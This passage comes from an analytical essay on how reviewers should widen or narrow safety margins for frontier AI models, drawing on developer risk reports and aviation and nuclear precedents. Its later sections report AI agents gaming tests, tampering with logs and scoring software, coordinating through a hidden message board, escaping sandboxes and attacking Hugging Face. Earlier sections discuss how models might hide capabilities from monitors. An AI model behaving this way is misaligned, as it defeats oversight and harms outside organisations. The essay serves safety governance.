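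Apollo's claims show the strengths of both positions. The claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use is worth testing because a single clear case would disprove it. But to confirm it, Apollo would have to know what share of attempts OpenAI's monitors catch. The claim that training didn't reward subversion is vaguer, because OpenAI would first have to say how strong a reward must be to count.

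A numerical claim can also be hard to check. Anthropic said "not yet by a factor of 2", but METR, with far more access than most outsiders, couldn't estimate a closely related number precisely. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

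Cotra is right about the state of the science, particularly on concealment. But a request for a smaller margin is narrower than a general claim that a company is safe. If the reviewer has set the standard beforehand, the developer has to claim something specific that an evaluator can check, such as that at most 7.3% of dangerous models would pass a given test. If nobody can formulate such a claim yet, the developer can still publish evidence for others to study, but the component should keep its default value.

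### The provenance discount

The credit scales for elicitation, concealment and safeguards grade how thorough the work was. They don't grade how far the reviewer can believe the account of it. A provenance discount does this by reducing the credit according to who produced the evidence and who could check it. If the reviewer keeps a share s of the credit c, the earlier formula for reducing a default factor F becomes

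F^(1 − c × s).

The table applies this to an illustrative factor of 5 and evidence that would earn three-quarters credit. Both the shares and the credit are matters of judgement.

| Who produced the evidence and who could check it | Share of credit kept | The factor of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which shows outsiders only a summary | None | 5 |
| The developer, after an independent evaluator has checked its reasoning against unredacted records | One quarter | 3.7 |
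| The same, and the evaluator has repeated a random sample of the tests | One half | 2.7 |
| An independent evaluator, using its own tests and the access it asked for | Three quarters | 2.0 |
| The same, and other independent teams have the evidence and access to repeat the work | All | 1.5 |

*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* describes "AI Assurance Levels", a related scale that grades audits from basic transparency to verification strong enough for a treaty. A reviewer could use these levels in place of the rows above once evaluators have agreed on what each one requires.

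Some rows of the credit scales already require an outside team, but using one doesn't cancel the discount. If the developer chose the team, limited what it could examine and edited its report, the reviewer can't tell whether the work was thorough. Someone who can read only the public version of a heavily redacted report should also reduce its credit by moving it up a row in the table, but a regulator who has read the whole report need not.

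The discount applies only to reassuring evidence. A developer has little reason to invent a dangerous test result, so the reviewer should give such a result full weight. The same applies to an employee's warning that the evaluator has confirmed. If the reviewer also discounted a developer's evidence of danger by three-quarters, the developer could make its model look safer by doing all the testing itself.

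Small developers may object that they can't afford an independent evaluator or can't find one who is free. A central fund would cover the cost. When evaluators are scarce, the reviewer can offer the cheaper option in the middle of the table, in which the developer runs the tests and an evaluator spends a few days repeating a random sample. In the example, this still lowers the factor from 5 to 2.7.

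## Deciding how far to reduce the margin

A developer that asks for a smaller margin will usually submit several favourable results, such as a low capability score, a clean alignment audit and a month of failed attacks on its filters. Together, these can be much weaker evidence than they seem, because a single flaw may have produced all of them.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose a developer runs three checks, and each one misses 30% of dangerous models (an invented figure). If the checks are independent, the share of dangerous models that all three miss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

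Now suppose that a tenth of dangerous models get past every check for one shared reason, for instance because they recognise tests. Each check still misses 30% of dangerous models overall. Ten of those 30 percentage points come from the shared reason, so the other 20 come from the remaining 90% of models, and the check misses 0.20/0.90, or about 22%, of those. If the checks are independent for these remaining models, the share that all three miss is

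0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11.

Each check is individually as accurate as before, but the three together now let through 11% of dangerous models instead of 2.7%. If safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio of three passes drops from 37 to 9. The earlier standard for a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous was 12, so three passes fall short if the checks share this weakness, although they would be enough if the checks were independent.

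More checks of the same kind would barely help. A fourth would lower the 11% to 10.2%, and no number of them could lower it below 10%. But a fourth check that caught half of the models with the shared trick, and no others, would lower it to about 6% and raise the ratio to about 17. The reviewer should ask for that check, even though on its own it would miss 95% of dangerous models.

A developer can measure the overlap by running all its checks on the same planted models and recording which ones each check misses. If the checks were independent, the second would miss 30% of the models that got past the first. In the example with a shared weakness, it misses 48% of them, and the third misses 76% of those that got past the first two. Planted models have only the weaknesses that someone thought to plant, so the real overlap may be larger.

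A reviewer who wants to discount the evidence because its errors may be correlated should name the suspected shared cause and the results that depend on it, so that the developer can test whether the problem is real. If the reviewer says only that the errors might be correlated, the developer can fairly object that a sceptic can always imagine some shared cause.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

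Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good case to practise on because the company splits its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims and rates its confidence in most of them in words. The claims cover Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. The danger is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering safety research results.

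As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic sorts misalignment into kinds and treats the risk from each kind as a product:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nothing stops.

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think its models have it. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions so narrow that training and tests could plausibly miss it. The last column of the table shows what would happen to each claim if Claim 1 were wrong.

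| Claim | Anthropic's confidence | If models can in fact hide well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "Unlikely" | This claim is the one that has failed |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" | Weaker, since the visible problems may be part of worse ones |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment is pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Much weaker, since a model that hides also has a clean history |
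| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts | "Low" | Much weaker, for the same reason |
| 5. Controls stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely"; "somewhat likely" for use outside the company | Weaker, since someone has to notice the problem first |
| 6. Controls stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Weaker, for the same reason |
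| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | No probability word | Little changed |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | "Low" | Somewhat weaker, since a planted fault would be harder to find |

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to undermine the oversight that people rely on to judge and control it. Many of the later claims rest on the same argument, that Anthropic has seen no sign of some problem and would have seen one because its models are bad at hiding. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

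A rough calculation shows how much depends on that one claim. Say there is a 10% chance that models can hide well. If they can't, a serious problem has a 1% chance of getting past everything Anthropic does. If they can, the chance is 50%. (All three numbers are invented.) The overall chance is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

and 85% of it comes from the doubt about Claim 1. If Anthropic halved the 1% by improving all its other evidence, the total would fall only to 5.5%. If it halved the doubt about Claim 1, the total would fall to 3.5%.

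The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly when tested on their ability to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, and disguise their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and hide its abilities. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true over time. That seems right, so a developer has to prove the claim again for each new model.

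Claim 3 shows how combining arguments can increase confidence. Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" from four lines of evidence, none of which supports that conclusion alone. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each support "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and its review of the training process each support only "somewhat unlikely".

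Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, both for someone who started at even odds. These percentages are illustrations, not Anthropic's. The four lines of evidence then have likelihood ratios of 4, 4, 1.9 and 1.9. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to about 55 and the chance of pervasive misalignment falls to 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four depend on the assumption that the models can't hide misalignment, the chance stays close to the 20% that the strongest one gives alone. The actual chance is probably between the two, because a review of the training process depends less on that assumption than a clean history does.

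In Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to act many times to cause most kinds of harm inside the company, that many of those acts would be monitored, and that the monitors would catch at least one. As with monitoring for misuse, repetition helps only if each act gives the monitors a new chance to detect the model. A way of hiding that works once will probably work every time, in which case the monitors are little more likely to catch the model after 50 acts than after one.

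Monitoring can also miss incidents that the model isn't trying to hide. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The wider scan is much better evidence than the first, though both relied on Claude to read the transcripts.

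Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument:

- models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes;
- capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow;
- models may recognise tests more often than it believes;
- context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Three of these are ways a problem can go undetected, and each affects several claims at once. A reviewer who discounts each claim a little, separately, will therefore discount too little overall.

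Claim 7 has a separate weakness, which is that Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe may be incomplete. The pathways include a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds little argument for the list beyond staff having tried hard to think of everything. Mowshowitz adds that having an answer to eight threats proves little about a ninth, because the company prepared for those eight in particular. The list covers deliberate harm but not honest mistakes, and he regards most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in as incidental harm. The margin component for missing threat scenarios is meant to cover such omissions.

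Anthropic concludes that its claims imply a "very low" risk, but it rates the risk "low" because it has become less certain. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the February rating was "very low", and Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Moving from "very low" to "low" in effect adds a safety margin, but nobody can tell how wide it is. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the risk from automated AI research stayed at "low", though with noticeably less confidence because the best tests had stopped being informative, so the same rating can cover quite different amounts of doubt.

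The outside check was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither. Because they didn't see the records behind the report, their review wouldn't quite qualify for even the one-quarter share in the provenance discount.

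Anthropic may well be right that these models pose little risk of this kind, and it deserves credit for an argument clear enough that outsiders can find the weak claim. But a reviewer deciding on a margin should treat Claims 2 to 6 as depending on one piece of evidence about concealment, and count that evidence only once.

### OpenAI's training safety cases

OpenAI wants developers to make this kind of argument before a model is finished. Sam Altman thinks older safety policies focused on releases and didn't cover development (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI*). OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly.

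OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

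Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a case that covers the model's alignment, the barriers around it and the monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
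4. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is valid.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is the most useful part for a decision about margins, because the person writing it has the job of looking for a flaw that several arguments share. A reviewer should ask to read it along with the training team's answer. It can't replace an outside check, because it comes from a colleague who may share the team's blind spots and its wish to see the run go ahead.

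Having several vetoes adds less protection than it seems to. A veto is stronger than a vote because only one leader has to notice the problem. But if the leaders all read the same document and it leaves out a fact they need, they will tend to miss the problem together, like the three checks above.

Under OpenAI's pause plan, the case stops counting as soon as a new fact undermines it. A periodic report like Anthropic's, which SiliconANGLE says comes out every three to six months, needs a similar rule for the time between reports.

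### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have already reduced a large safety margin step by step. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if that engine stops too, it can only glide. American rules therefore kept twins close to airports. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states that an airline needs special authorisation to fly a twin on a route with any point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured as flying time on one engine in still air. According to the Federal Register (2003), the FAA began allowing certain twins beyond 60 minutes in 1985, under a programme that it carefully controlled and monitored.

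The measure that earns a longer route is the rate at which engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K* requires a 12-month rolling average for the whole world fleet of the same aircraft and engine combination. The rates that a fleet has to maintain after approval appear in the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces:

| Longest permitted flying time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, at most |
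|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once all airlines have made the required corrections |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 |

The FAA can first approve an aircraft at the 120-minute level with a rate as high as 0.05, but only if the manufacturer lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. If the rate rises later, the FAA can withdraw the approval.

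A simple formula shows why the shutdown rate is such a good measure. Let λ be the rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight and d the length of the diversion to an airport, both in hours. One of the two engines stops during the flight with a probability of about 2λT, and the other then stops during the diversion with a probability of about λd. The chance of losing both is therefore about

2λT × λd = 2λ²Td.

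For an eight-hour flight, the formula gives about 1 in 12 million with a two-hour diversion at the 0.05 rate, and about 1 in 52 million with a three-hour diversion at the 0.02 rate. The second case is safer despite its longer diversion because its rate is lower, and the formula squares the rate but not the diversion time.

The formula assumes that the engines fail independently. But a mechanic could make the same mistake on both, so American maintenance rules for these flights generally bar airlines from working on the same critical system of both engines during one visit. A reviewer of AI checks should likewise directly address causes that could make several checks fail together.

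AI developers have no measurement comparable to the engine shutdown rate. Engine shutdowns are rare enough to tolerate but common enough to count. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, an eight-hour twin-engine flight has one about once in 6,200 flights. Shutdowns are also impossible to overlook, and simple arithmetic connects them to the risk of catastrophe. A near miss involving an AI model can go unnoticed, and no simple arithmetic connects it to a catastrophe. A model may also learn to behave well when it is being tested, which an engine can't do. Finally, an engine type stays in service for decades, so a 12-month average describes the engines that will fly next year, while a frontier model may have a successor within weeks.

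Some AI measurements resemble a shutdown rate, but each covers only one component of the margin, and neither of the two described here measures the whole risk. One is the gap between a developer's score and an outside team's score, which indicates under-elicitation. The other is the effort needed to get a useful set of answers past the filters, which indicates how well the safeguards work.

### The terms of a reduction

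The aviation programme is still a good model for how to structure a decision. A reviewer has to settle how large one step can be, which parts of the margin can never be removed, when the reduction ends and which uses it covers.

The diversion limit for twin-engine aircraft rose from 60 minutes to 120 and then to 180, with some increases as small as 15%, from 120 to 138 minutes and from 180 to 207. For AI, a workable rule is that no single decision may cut the margin by more than half. The reviewer may have misjudged evidence that seems to justify a larger cut, and a small mistake is easier to reverse. This rule would delay a developer with excellent evidence, so the next reduction should be available as soon as the first has produced new evidence, such as a second round of independent tests.

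Part of the margin should remain no matter what evidence the developer submits. This permanent floor covers missing scenarios, new attacks and theft. Concealment raises the floor for now, because no developer can yet earn more than half credit for addressing it. A floor also prevents a long series of small, reasonable reductions from eliminating the margin.

Every reduction should expire on a fixed date or with a new version of the model, whichever comes first. Some evidence can carry over to the new version. The FAA lets manufacturers count experience from another aircraft, but a significant part of it must come from the aircraft they want approved. A developer could likewise use an older model's results to shorten the tests on a new one, but not to replace them.

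If important evidence is still pending, the reduction should expire when it arrives. Anthropic published its Risk Report in August without having reviewed transcripts of a British government test in which Mythos 5 took actions that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who had reduced the concealment component in August should have reopened the decision the day the assessment appeared.

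Finally, the reviewer has to specify the conditions of use that the reduction covers. Even when an aircraft is approved for a longer route, each airline needs its own maintenance programme to fly it. According to CustomsMobile, an airline that moves from 120 to 138 minutes also has to train its maintenance, dispatch and flight crews in the differences. Someone reviewing an AI model can similarly approve it for certain users, tools and permissions, and keep the default margin for everything else.

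### A request to cut the margin from 30 to 5

A company called Cedar wants to offer a new model to the public through its own servers. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 500,000 per year, and the reviewer's limit is 1 in 100,000. The default margin of 30 raises the estimate to 6 times the limit, so the model fails. Cedar would pass with a margin of 5 and asks for that. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The margin of 30 covers all five components, so some of them have smaller defaults than in earlier examples.

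For later capability gains, Cedar shows that the scores of three older models hardly rose in the six months after their release. The reviewer considers this worth half credit. But Cedar's own staff did the retests, and an outside evaluator only checked their reasoning against the records. Under the provenance discount, Cedar keeps a quarter of the credit, and the factor falls from 2 to

2^(1 − 1/2 × 1/4) ≈ 1.83.

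The evidence on under-elicitation is much better. An independent team with all the access it asked for trained the model on the dangerous tasks, ran its own tests and found little that Cedar had missed. This evidence earns three-quarters credit, and Cedar keeps three-quarters of that credit, so the factor falls from 2.5 to 1.49.

Cedar submits three clean results on concealment, from an audit for hidden goals, a set of behaviour tests and a review of the model's written reasoning. Each method misses 30% of planted models. Cedar multiplies the three miss rates, gets 2.7% and asks for half credit. The outside evaluator runs all three methods on the same 100 planted models, and 11 evade all of them. Those 11 plan without writing anything down, and each method relies partly on what the model writes. A combined miss rate of 11% gives a likelihood ratio of about 9, below the threshold of 12 that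 the reviewer had published. With only 100 planted models, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%, so the ratio could be as low as 5.

The reviewer gives no credit for the three results. But Cedar also trained the model on correct solutions to every task its argument relies on, and used the higher scores in its estimate. This earns a quarter credit, and Cedar keeps half of that because the evaluator repeated a random sample. The factor for concealment falls from 2 to 1.83.

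Outside experts read Cedar's list of threat scenarios and added two. Cedar included both in its risk estimate, which is now more accurate. But because the list lacked two scenarios last month, it probably lacks others, so the factor for missing scenarios stays at 1.5.

The safeguard tests met the requirements for half credit and confirmed the effort that Cedar's estimate assumes. Cedar keeps half of that credit because it ran most of the tests itself and the evaluator repeated only a sample. The factor falls from 2 to 1.68.

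| Component | Default | Cedar's proposal | Credit earned | Share kept | Reviewer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later capability gains | 2 | 1.4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.83 |
| Under-elicitation | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.49 |
| Concealment | 2 | 1.4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.83 |
| Missing threat scenarios | 1.5 | 1.3 | None | – | 1.5 |
| Safeguard failure | 2 | 1.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.68 |
| Margin (product) | 30 | 5 | | | About 13 |

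Cedar asks the reviewer to treat the five errors as independent, but the reviewer multiplied the factors to get the default of 30 and continues to multiply them.

The evidence supports a margin of about 13. A single decision can cut the margin by at most half, so the reviewer sets it at 15. At 15, a public release would exceed the limit threefold, so the reviewer refuses it.

Cedar then proposes to admit only vetted organisations, which it says would cut the risk sixfold, to 1 in 3 million. An outside team that posed as customers got past the vetting once, so the reviewer accepts only a threefold cut, to 1 in 1.5 million. Multiplying by 15 gives exactly 1 in 100,000, so the restricted release passes. The restriction lowers the risk estimate, so the reviewer doesn't also count it as part of the margin.

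The ruling sets these conditions:

- Cedar may serve only vetted organisations, and may not give the model tools or permissions that the tests didn't cover.
- The margin of 15 lasts for six months. It ends earlier if Cedar changes the model.
- The credit for safeguards lapses after three months without a new test, or as soon as Cedar changes them.
- When any credit lapses, the component returns to its default, and Cedar has to restrict the model further or withdraw it if the total then exceeds the limit.

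The last condition matters because the restricted release has no room to spare. If the safeguard credit alone lapsed, the evidence would support a margin of only about 15.1, just over the 15 in the ruling.

The reviewer also tells Cedar what evidence would earn a larger reduction. A check for hidden plans that doesn't depend on written reasoning could raise the concealment credit to a half, if it also worked on models of similar ability that a separate team had given hidden plans. An independent team could also redo the retests of older models. If Cedar kept three-quarters of the credit for both, the supported margin would fall to about 9. Cedar might do better to reduce the risk itself. If better safeguards brought the risk estimate for public release down to 1 in 1.5 million, Cedar could release the model to everyone at its current margin of 15.

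Many of these credits are judgement calls, so the reviewer should check whether the ruling depends on them. If Cedar kept all the credit it earned, as though independent teams had produced and repeated every result, the margin would be 6.3 and the public release would still fail. Stronger evidence might have justified Cedar's request. With half credit for later gains and the maximum credit available today for elicitation, concealment and safeguards, all from fully independent work, the margin would be about 4.5.

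## When evidence should raise the margin

Cedar's ruling lets credit lapse when a test gets old or the model changes. A reviewer also has to decide how to respond to bad news about a model that already has a smaller margin. If bad news never raises the margin, evidence can only shrink it, and chance alone will make it too small.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right margin for a model is 10 and each review's estimate of it is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A reviewer who accepts every estimate below the current margin and ignores the rest ends up with the lowest estimate. After five reviews, the margin is typically about 6, even though no single review was biased.

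### Why developers might stop looking

The main objection to raising margins is that developers do most of the searching for problems, and they will search less if what they find can be used to raise their margins. Suppose good evidence has cut the factor for under-elicitation from its default of 5 to 2. Another round of tests can only hurt the developer, because the factor stays at 2 if the tests find nothing and goes back to 5 if they find a hidden ability.

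One reply is that ignorance should cost at least as much as a bad finding. If credit lapses without fresh tests, a developer that stops looking goes back to 5 as well. This is nearly right, but it overlooks the risk estimate. A bad finding can raise the estimate as well as the margin, while ignorance raises only the margin:

| What the developer does | Estimate multiplied by | Factor | Combined effect |
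|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tests and finds nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds a problem that doubles the risk | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Finds the same problem and investigates it thoroughly | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Without the last row, a developer that sees a 20% chance of bad news should still test, because the average result is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is better than the 5 it gets by not testing. Above a 37.5% chance, it does better not to test, so the rule fails for the developers with the most reason to worry.

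The last row fixes this. If the developer can earn its credit back by investigating the problem, the worst result of testing is 4, and every developer gains by looking. This is also fair, because a well-understood problem leaves less doubt than an unexamined one. In general, looking is always worthwhile if

F ≥ k × F′,

where F is the default factor, k is how much the finding raises the risk estimate, and F′ is the factor after a thorough investigation.

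With these numbers, the condition holds up to k = 2.5. A developer that suspects something ten times worse than its estimate still has a reason not to look, and a default of 20 would be harsh on other developers. For problems that large, someone other than the developer has to look, such as an outside team that repeats tests at random or an employee with a protected way to report.

Developers also need some protection when they report promptly. Under the European Commission text, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and its deadlines could define "promptly". Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement.

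A developer that reports a finding by its deadline should face no penalty beyond the restored component of its margin. It shouldn't keep the smaller margin, because its honesty doesn't make the model any safer. A developer that hides a finding should lose every credit that depends on its own account. The reviewer can't protect developers from lawsuits or a falling share price, so they will still have some reason to keep quiet.

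### Raising quickly and lowering slowly

Weak evidence can justify raising a margin even when lowering it took strong evidence, because both decisions can follow from the same threshold. In the earlier calculation, a cut was the better choice only if the chance of danger was below 2%, and getting there from 20% took a likelihood ratio of 12. A model that had passed the strictest test in that example had a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a report then arrives that is 1.5 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Even this weak evidence raises the chance to 2.1%, so the cut is no longer justified.

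A margin that rises with every rumour but falls only after months of tests will usually be too wide. A competitor could also keep it wide by repeatedly publicising dubious jailbreaks.

The reviewer can avoid this by making the first increase provisional. The reviewer restores the component as soon as a credible report arrives, then has, say, 30 days to confirm or reject the report. If the reviewer rejects it, the previous margin returns without a new application. This policy can be worthwhile even if nine alarms in ten are false. If a mistaken cut is 49 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, nine false alarms do 9 units of harm, compared with 49 for one missed danger.

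OpenAI follows the same order on a scale of minutes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitors page the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

### A higher estimate and a wider margin

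In the rule R × M ≤ L, bad news can raise R, M or both. If testers find that a model can do something dangerous, R goes up. If they find that their method tends to miss dangerous abilities, M goes up, even if this model turns out to be harmless.

A surprise often justifies both. Suppose a developer's method puts the chance of a serious break-in by its own agents at 1% this year, and the reviewer is 95% confident that the method is sound. If it is unsound, suppose the chance is 50%. When a break-in happens, the two explanations have weights of

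- sound method, bad luck: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095
- unsound method: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

The chance that the method is unsound has risen from 5% to 72%. The developer has to correct its estimate of break-ins, and the reviewer should also widen the margin on every other estimate from the same method.

Past errors can indicate how much wider the margin should be. Say a developer has made five forecasts of test scores, each with a stated standard error of 3 points, and missed by 2, 7, 5, 8 and 6 points. The typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) is about 6 points, twice what the developer claimed. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to combine components, doubling the spread squares the factor, so a factor of 1.5 based on those forecasts should become 2.25.

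Not every surprise should raise the margin. A developer that gives each of a hundred events a 1% chance should expect about one of them to happen. The reviewer therefore needs the whole list of predictions, written down beforehand.

### The flow meters at Byron and Braidwood

American nuclear regulators cut a safety margin because a measurement had improved. Operators can't measure a reactor's heat output directly, so they calculate it largely from the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. For decades, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made plants analyse their emergency cooling as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for errors in this calculation.

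In 2000, the NRC began to accept a smaller allowance for measurement error from plants that could justify it. If a new ultrasonic flow meter cuts the error to 0.4%, a plant whose analysis covers 102% of its old power limit can be licensed at 102/1.004, or about 101.6% of that limit. Dozens of reactors have since received such increases, all below 2%.

The Byron and Braidwood nuclear plants in Illinois used ultrasonic meters to correct the readings of older flow meters, which tend to foul and read too high. Those high readings make operators run the reactor below its licensed power. In 2003, the plants' owner found that signal noise had made the ultrasonic readings too low, so reactors had been running above their licensed power. The NRC suspended its approval of that brand of meter in 2007.

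The evidence for the meters had shown that their readings were precise, but it hadn't ruled out a consistent error, which is more dangerous once the margin has gone. Suppose a meter reads 1.5% low. At a plant licensed at 100%, true power reaches 101.5%, which the old allowance covers. At a plant that has traded its allowance for a limit of 101.6%, true power reaches about 103.1%, which is higher than anyone had analysed.

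The owner had to correct its power estimate, and the NRC had to withdraw its trust in the meter, which affects the margin. The loss of trust wasn't permanent, as Byron and Braidwood won approval for a power increase of about 1.6% in 2014 with a different maker's meter.

For AI, an elicitation method corresponds to the flow meter. A precise method gives a team closely matching results every time, but it may still understate every model's ability. When someone finds such a flaw, the reviewer should restore the component for every model whose reduction relied on that method.

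### Triggers in the EU Code

The European safety chapter gives a usable list of events that should reopen a decision. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. Since that case includes the safety margin, the reviewer can assign a margin change to each event. The right-hand column below is a suggestion and doesn't come from the Code.

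| Trigger in the Code | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| The model's abilities, tendencies or uses change, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing time | Restore the components whose tests no longer match the model |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | Restore every component that could explain it until someone establishes the cause |
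| Better test methods appear, or something undermines the old ones | Restore under-elicitation or concealment until the developer has rerun the tests |
| Safeguards become less effective | Restore safeguard failure |
| A condition that the developer itself listed as fatal to its case comes true | Restore whatever the developer's case had reduced |
| A "safe reference model" loses that status | Restore the default margin at once for models that relied on it |

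Two details strengthen the list. An incident at one company counts for another if their models are similar, so a developer can't wait for its own agents to break into a system. A developer that deliberately changes a model must also finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

If a new test method could show that an approved model is far more capable than the old test suggested, the old test no longer supports a reduction in the margin. Developers may find this trigger unfair because the model hasn't changed, but the same was true of the Byron and Braidwood reactors when their owner found the fault in the meters.

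The Code is weakest on timing. It calls for updates "within a reasonable amount of time", with a limit of six months for a developer's most capable models. A developer also gets six months when its reference model loses that status. That is a fair deadline for producing new evidence to earn the reduction again, but the reviewer should restore the default margin on the first day.

### When AI companies raised their precautions

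No AI company has publicly raised an explicit numerical margin, but several have tightened precautions in response to evidence. These decisions differ in how much the company knew and whether a written rule required it to act.

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's scores on tests of biological and chemical weapons knowledge were too high for Anthropic to keep ruling the danger out. Once staff had made that judgment, the company's policy required stronger protections.

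**The Hugging Face break-in.** Evidence of actual misbehaviour arrived in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days, and they published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were running in separate sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them apart. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, summarises what happened:

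- Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test.
- About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat.
- They spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.
- The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

These findings bear on more than one component. The failed isolation was a safeguard failure, and an assessment that treated each agent separately would also have missed a scenario in which hundreds cooperate. The attempts to tamper with logs are a reason to widen the concealment component, even though the agents seem to have been after a better score. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators published on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. Since it surprised someone who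 studies this risk for a living, other experts' earlier estimates probably need wider margins too.

OpenAI relied more on judgement than on rules in its response. It immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once that work met new controls. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI admits that its monitors had not covered all training and testing with tools, and that it needs to go beyond its current framework. The wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

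The outside investigation was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, though Wijk and colleagues list 26 June as the start of the period in scope. In six days on site, the researchers could describe what the agents did, but probably could not establish why training produced such agents.

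METR has since called for deeper investigations of the worst incidents, led or reviewed by independent researchers who can run the models and study the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A reviewer can encourage such investigations by keeping every suspect component at its default until an investigation is complete.

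OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its Astra model. The evidence came from a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, not from an incident. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Earlier models had reached only "High", the level below.

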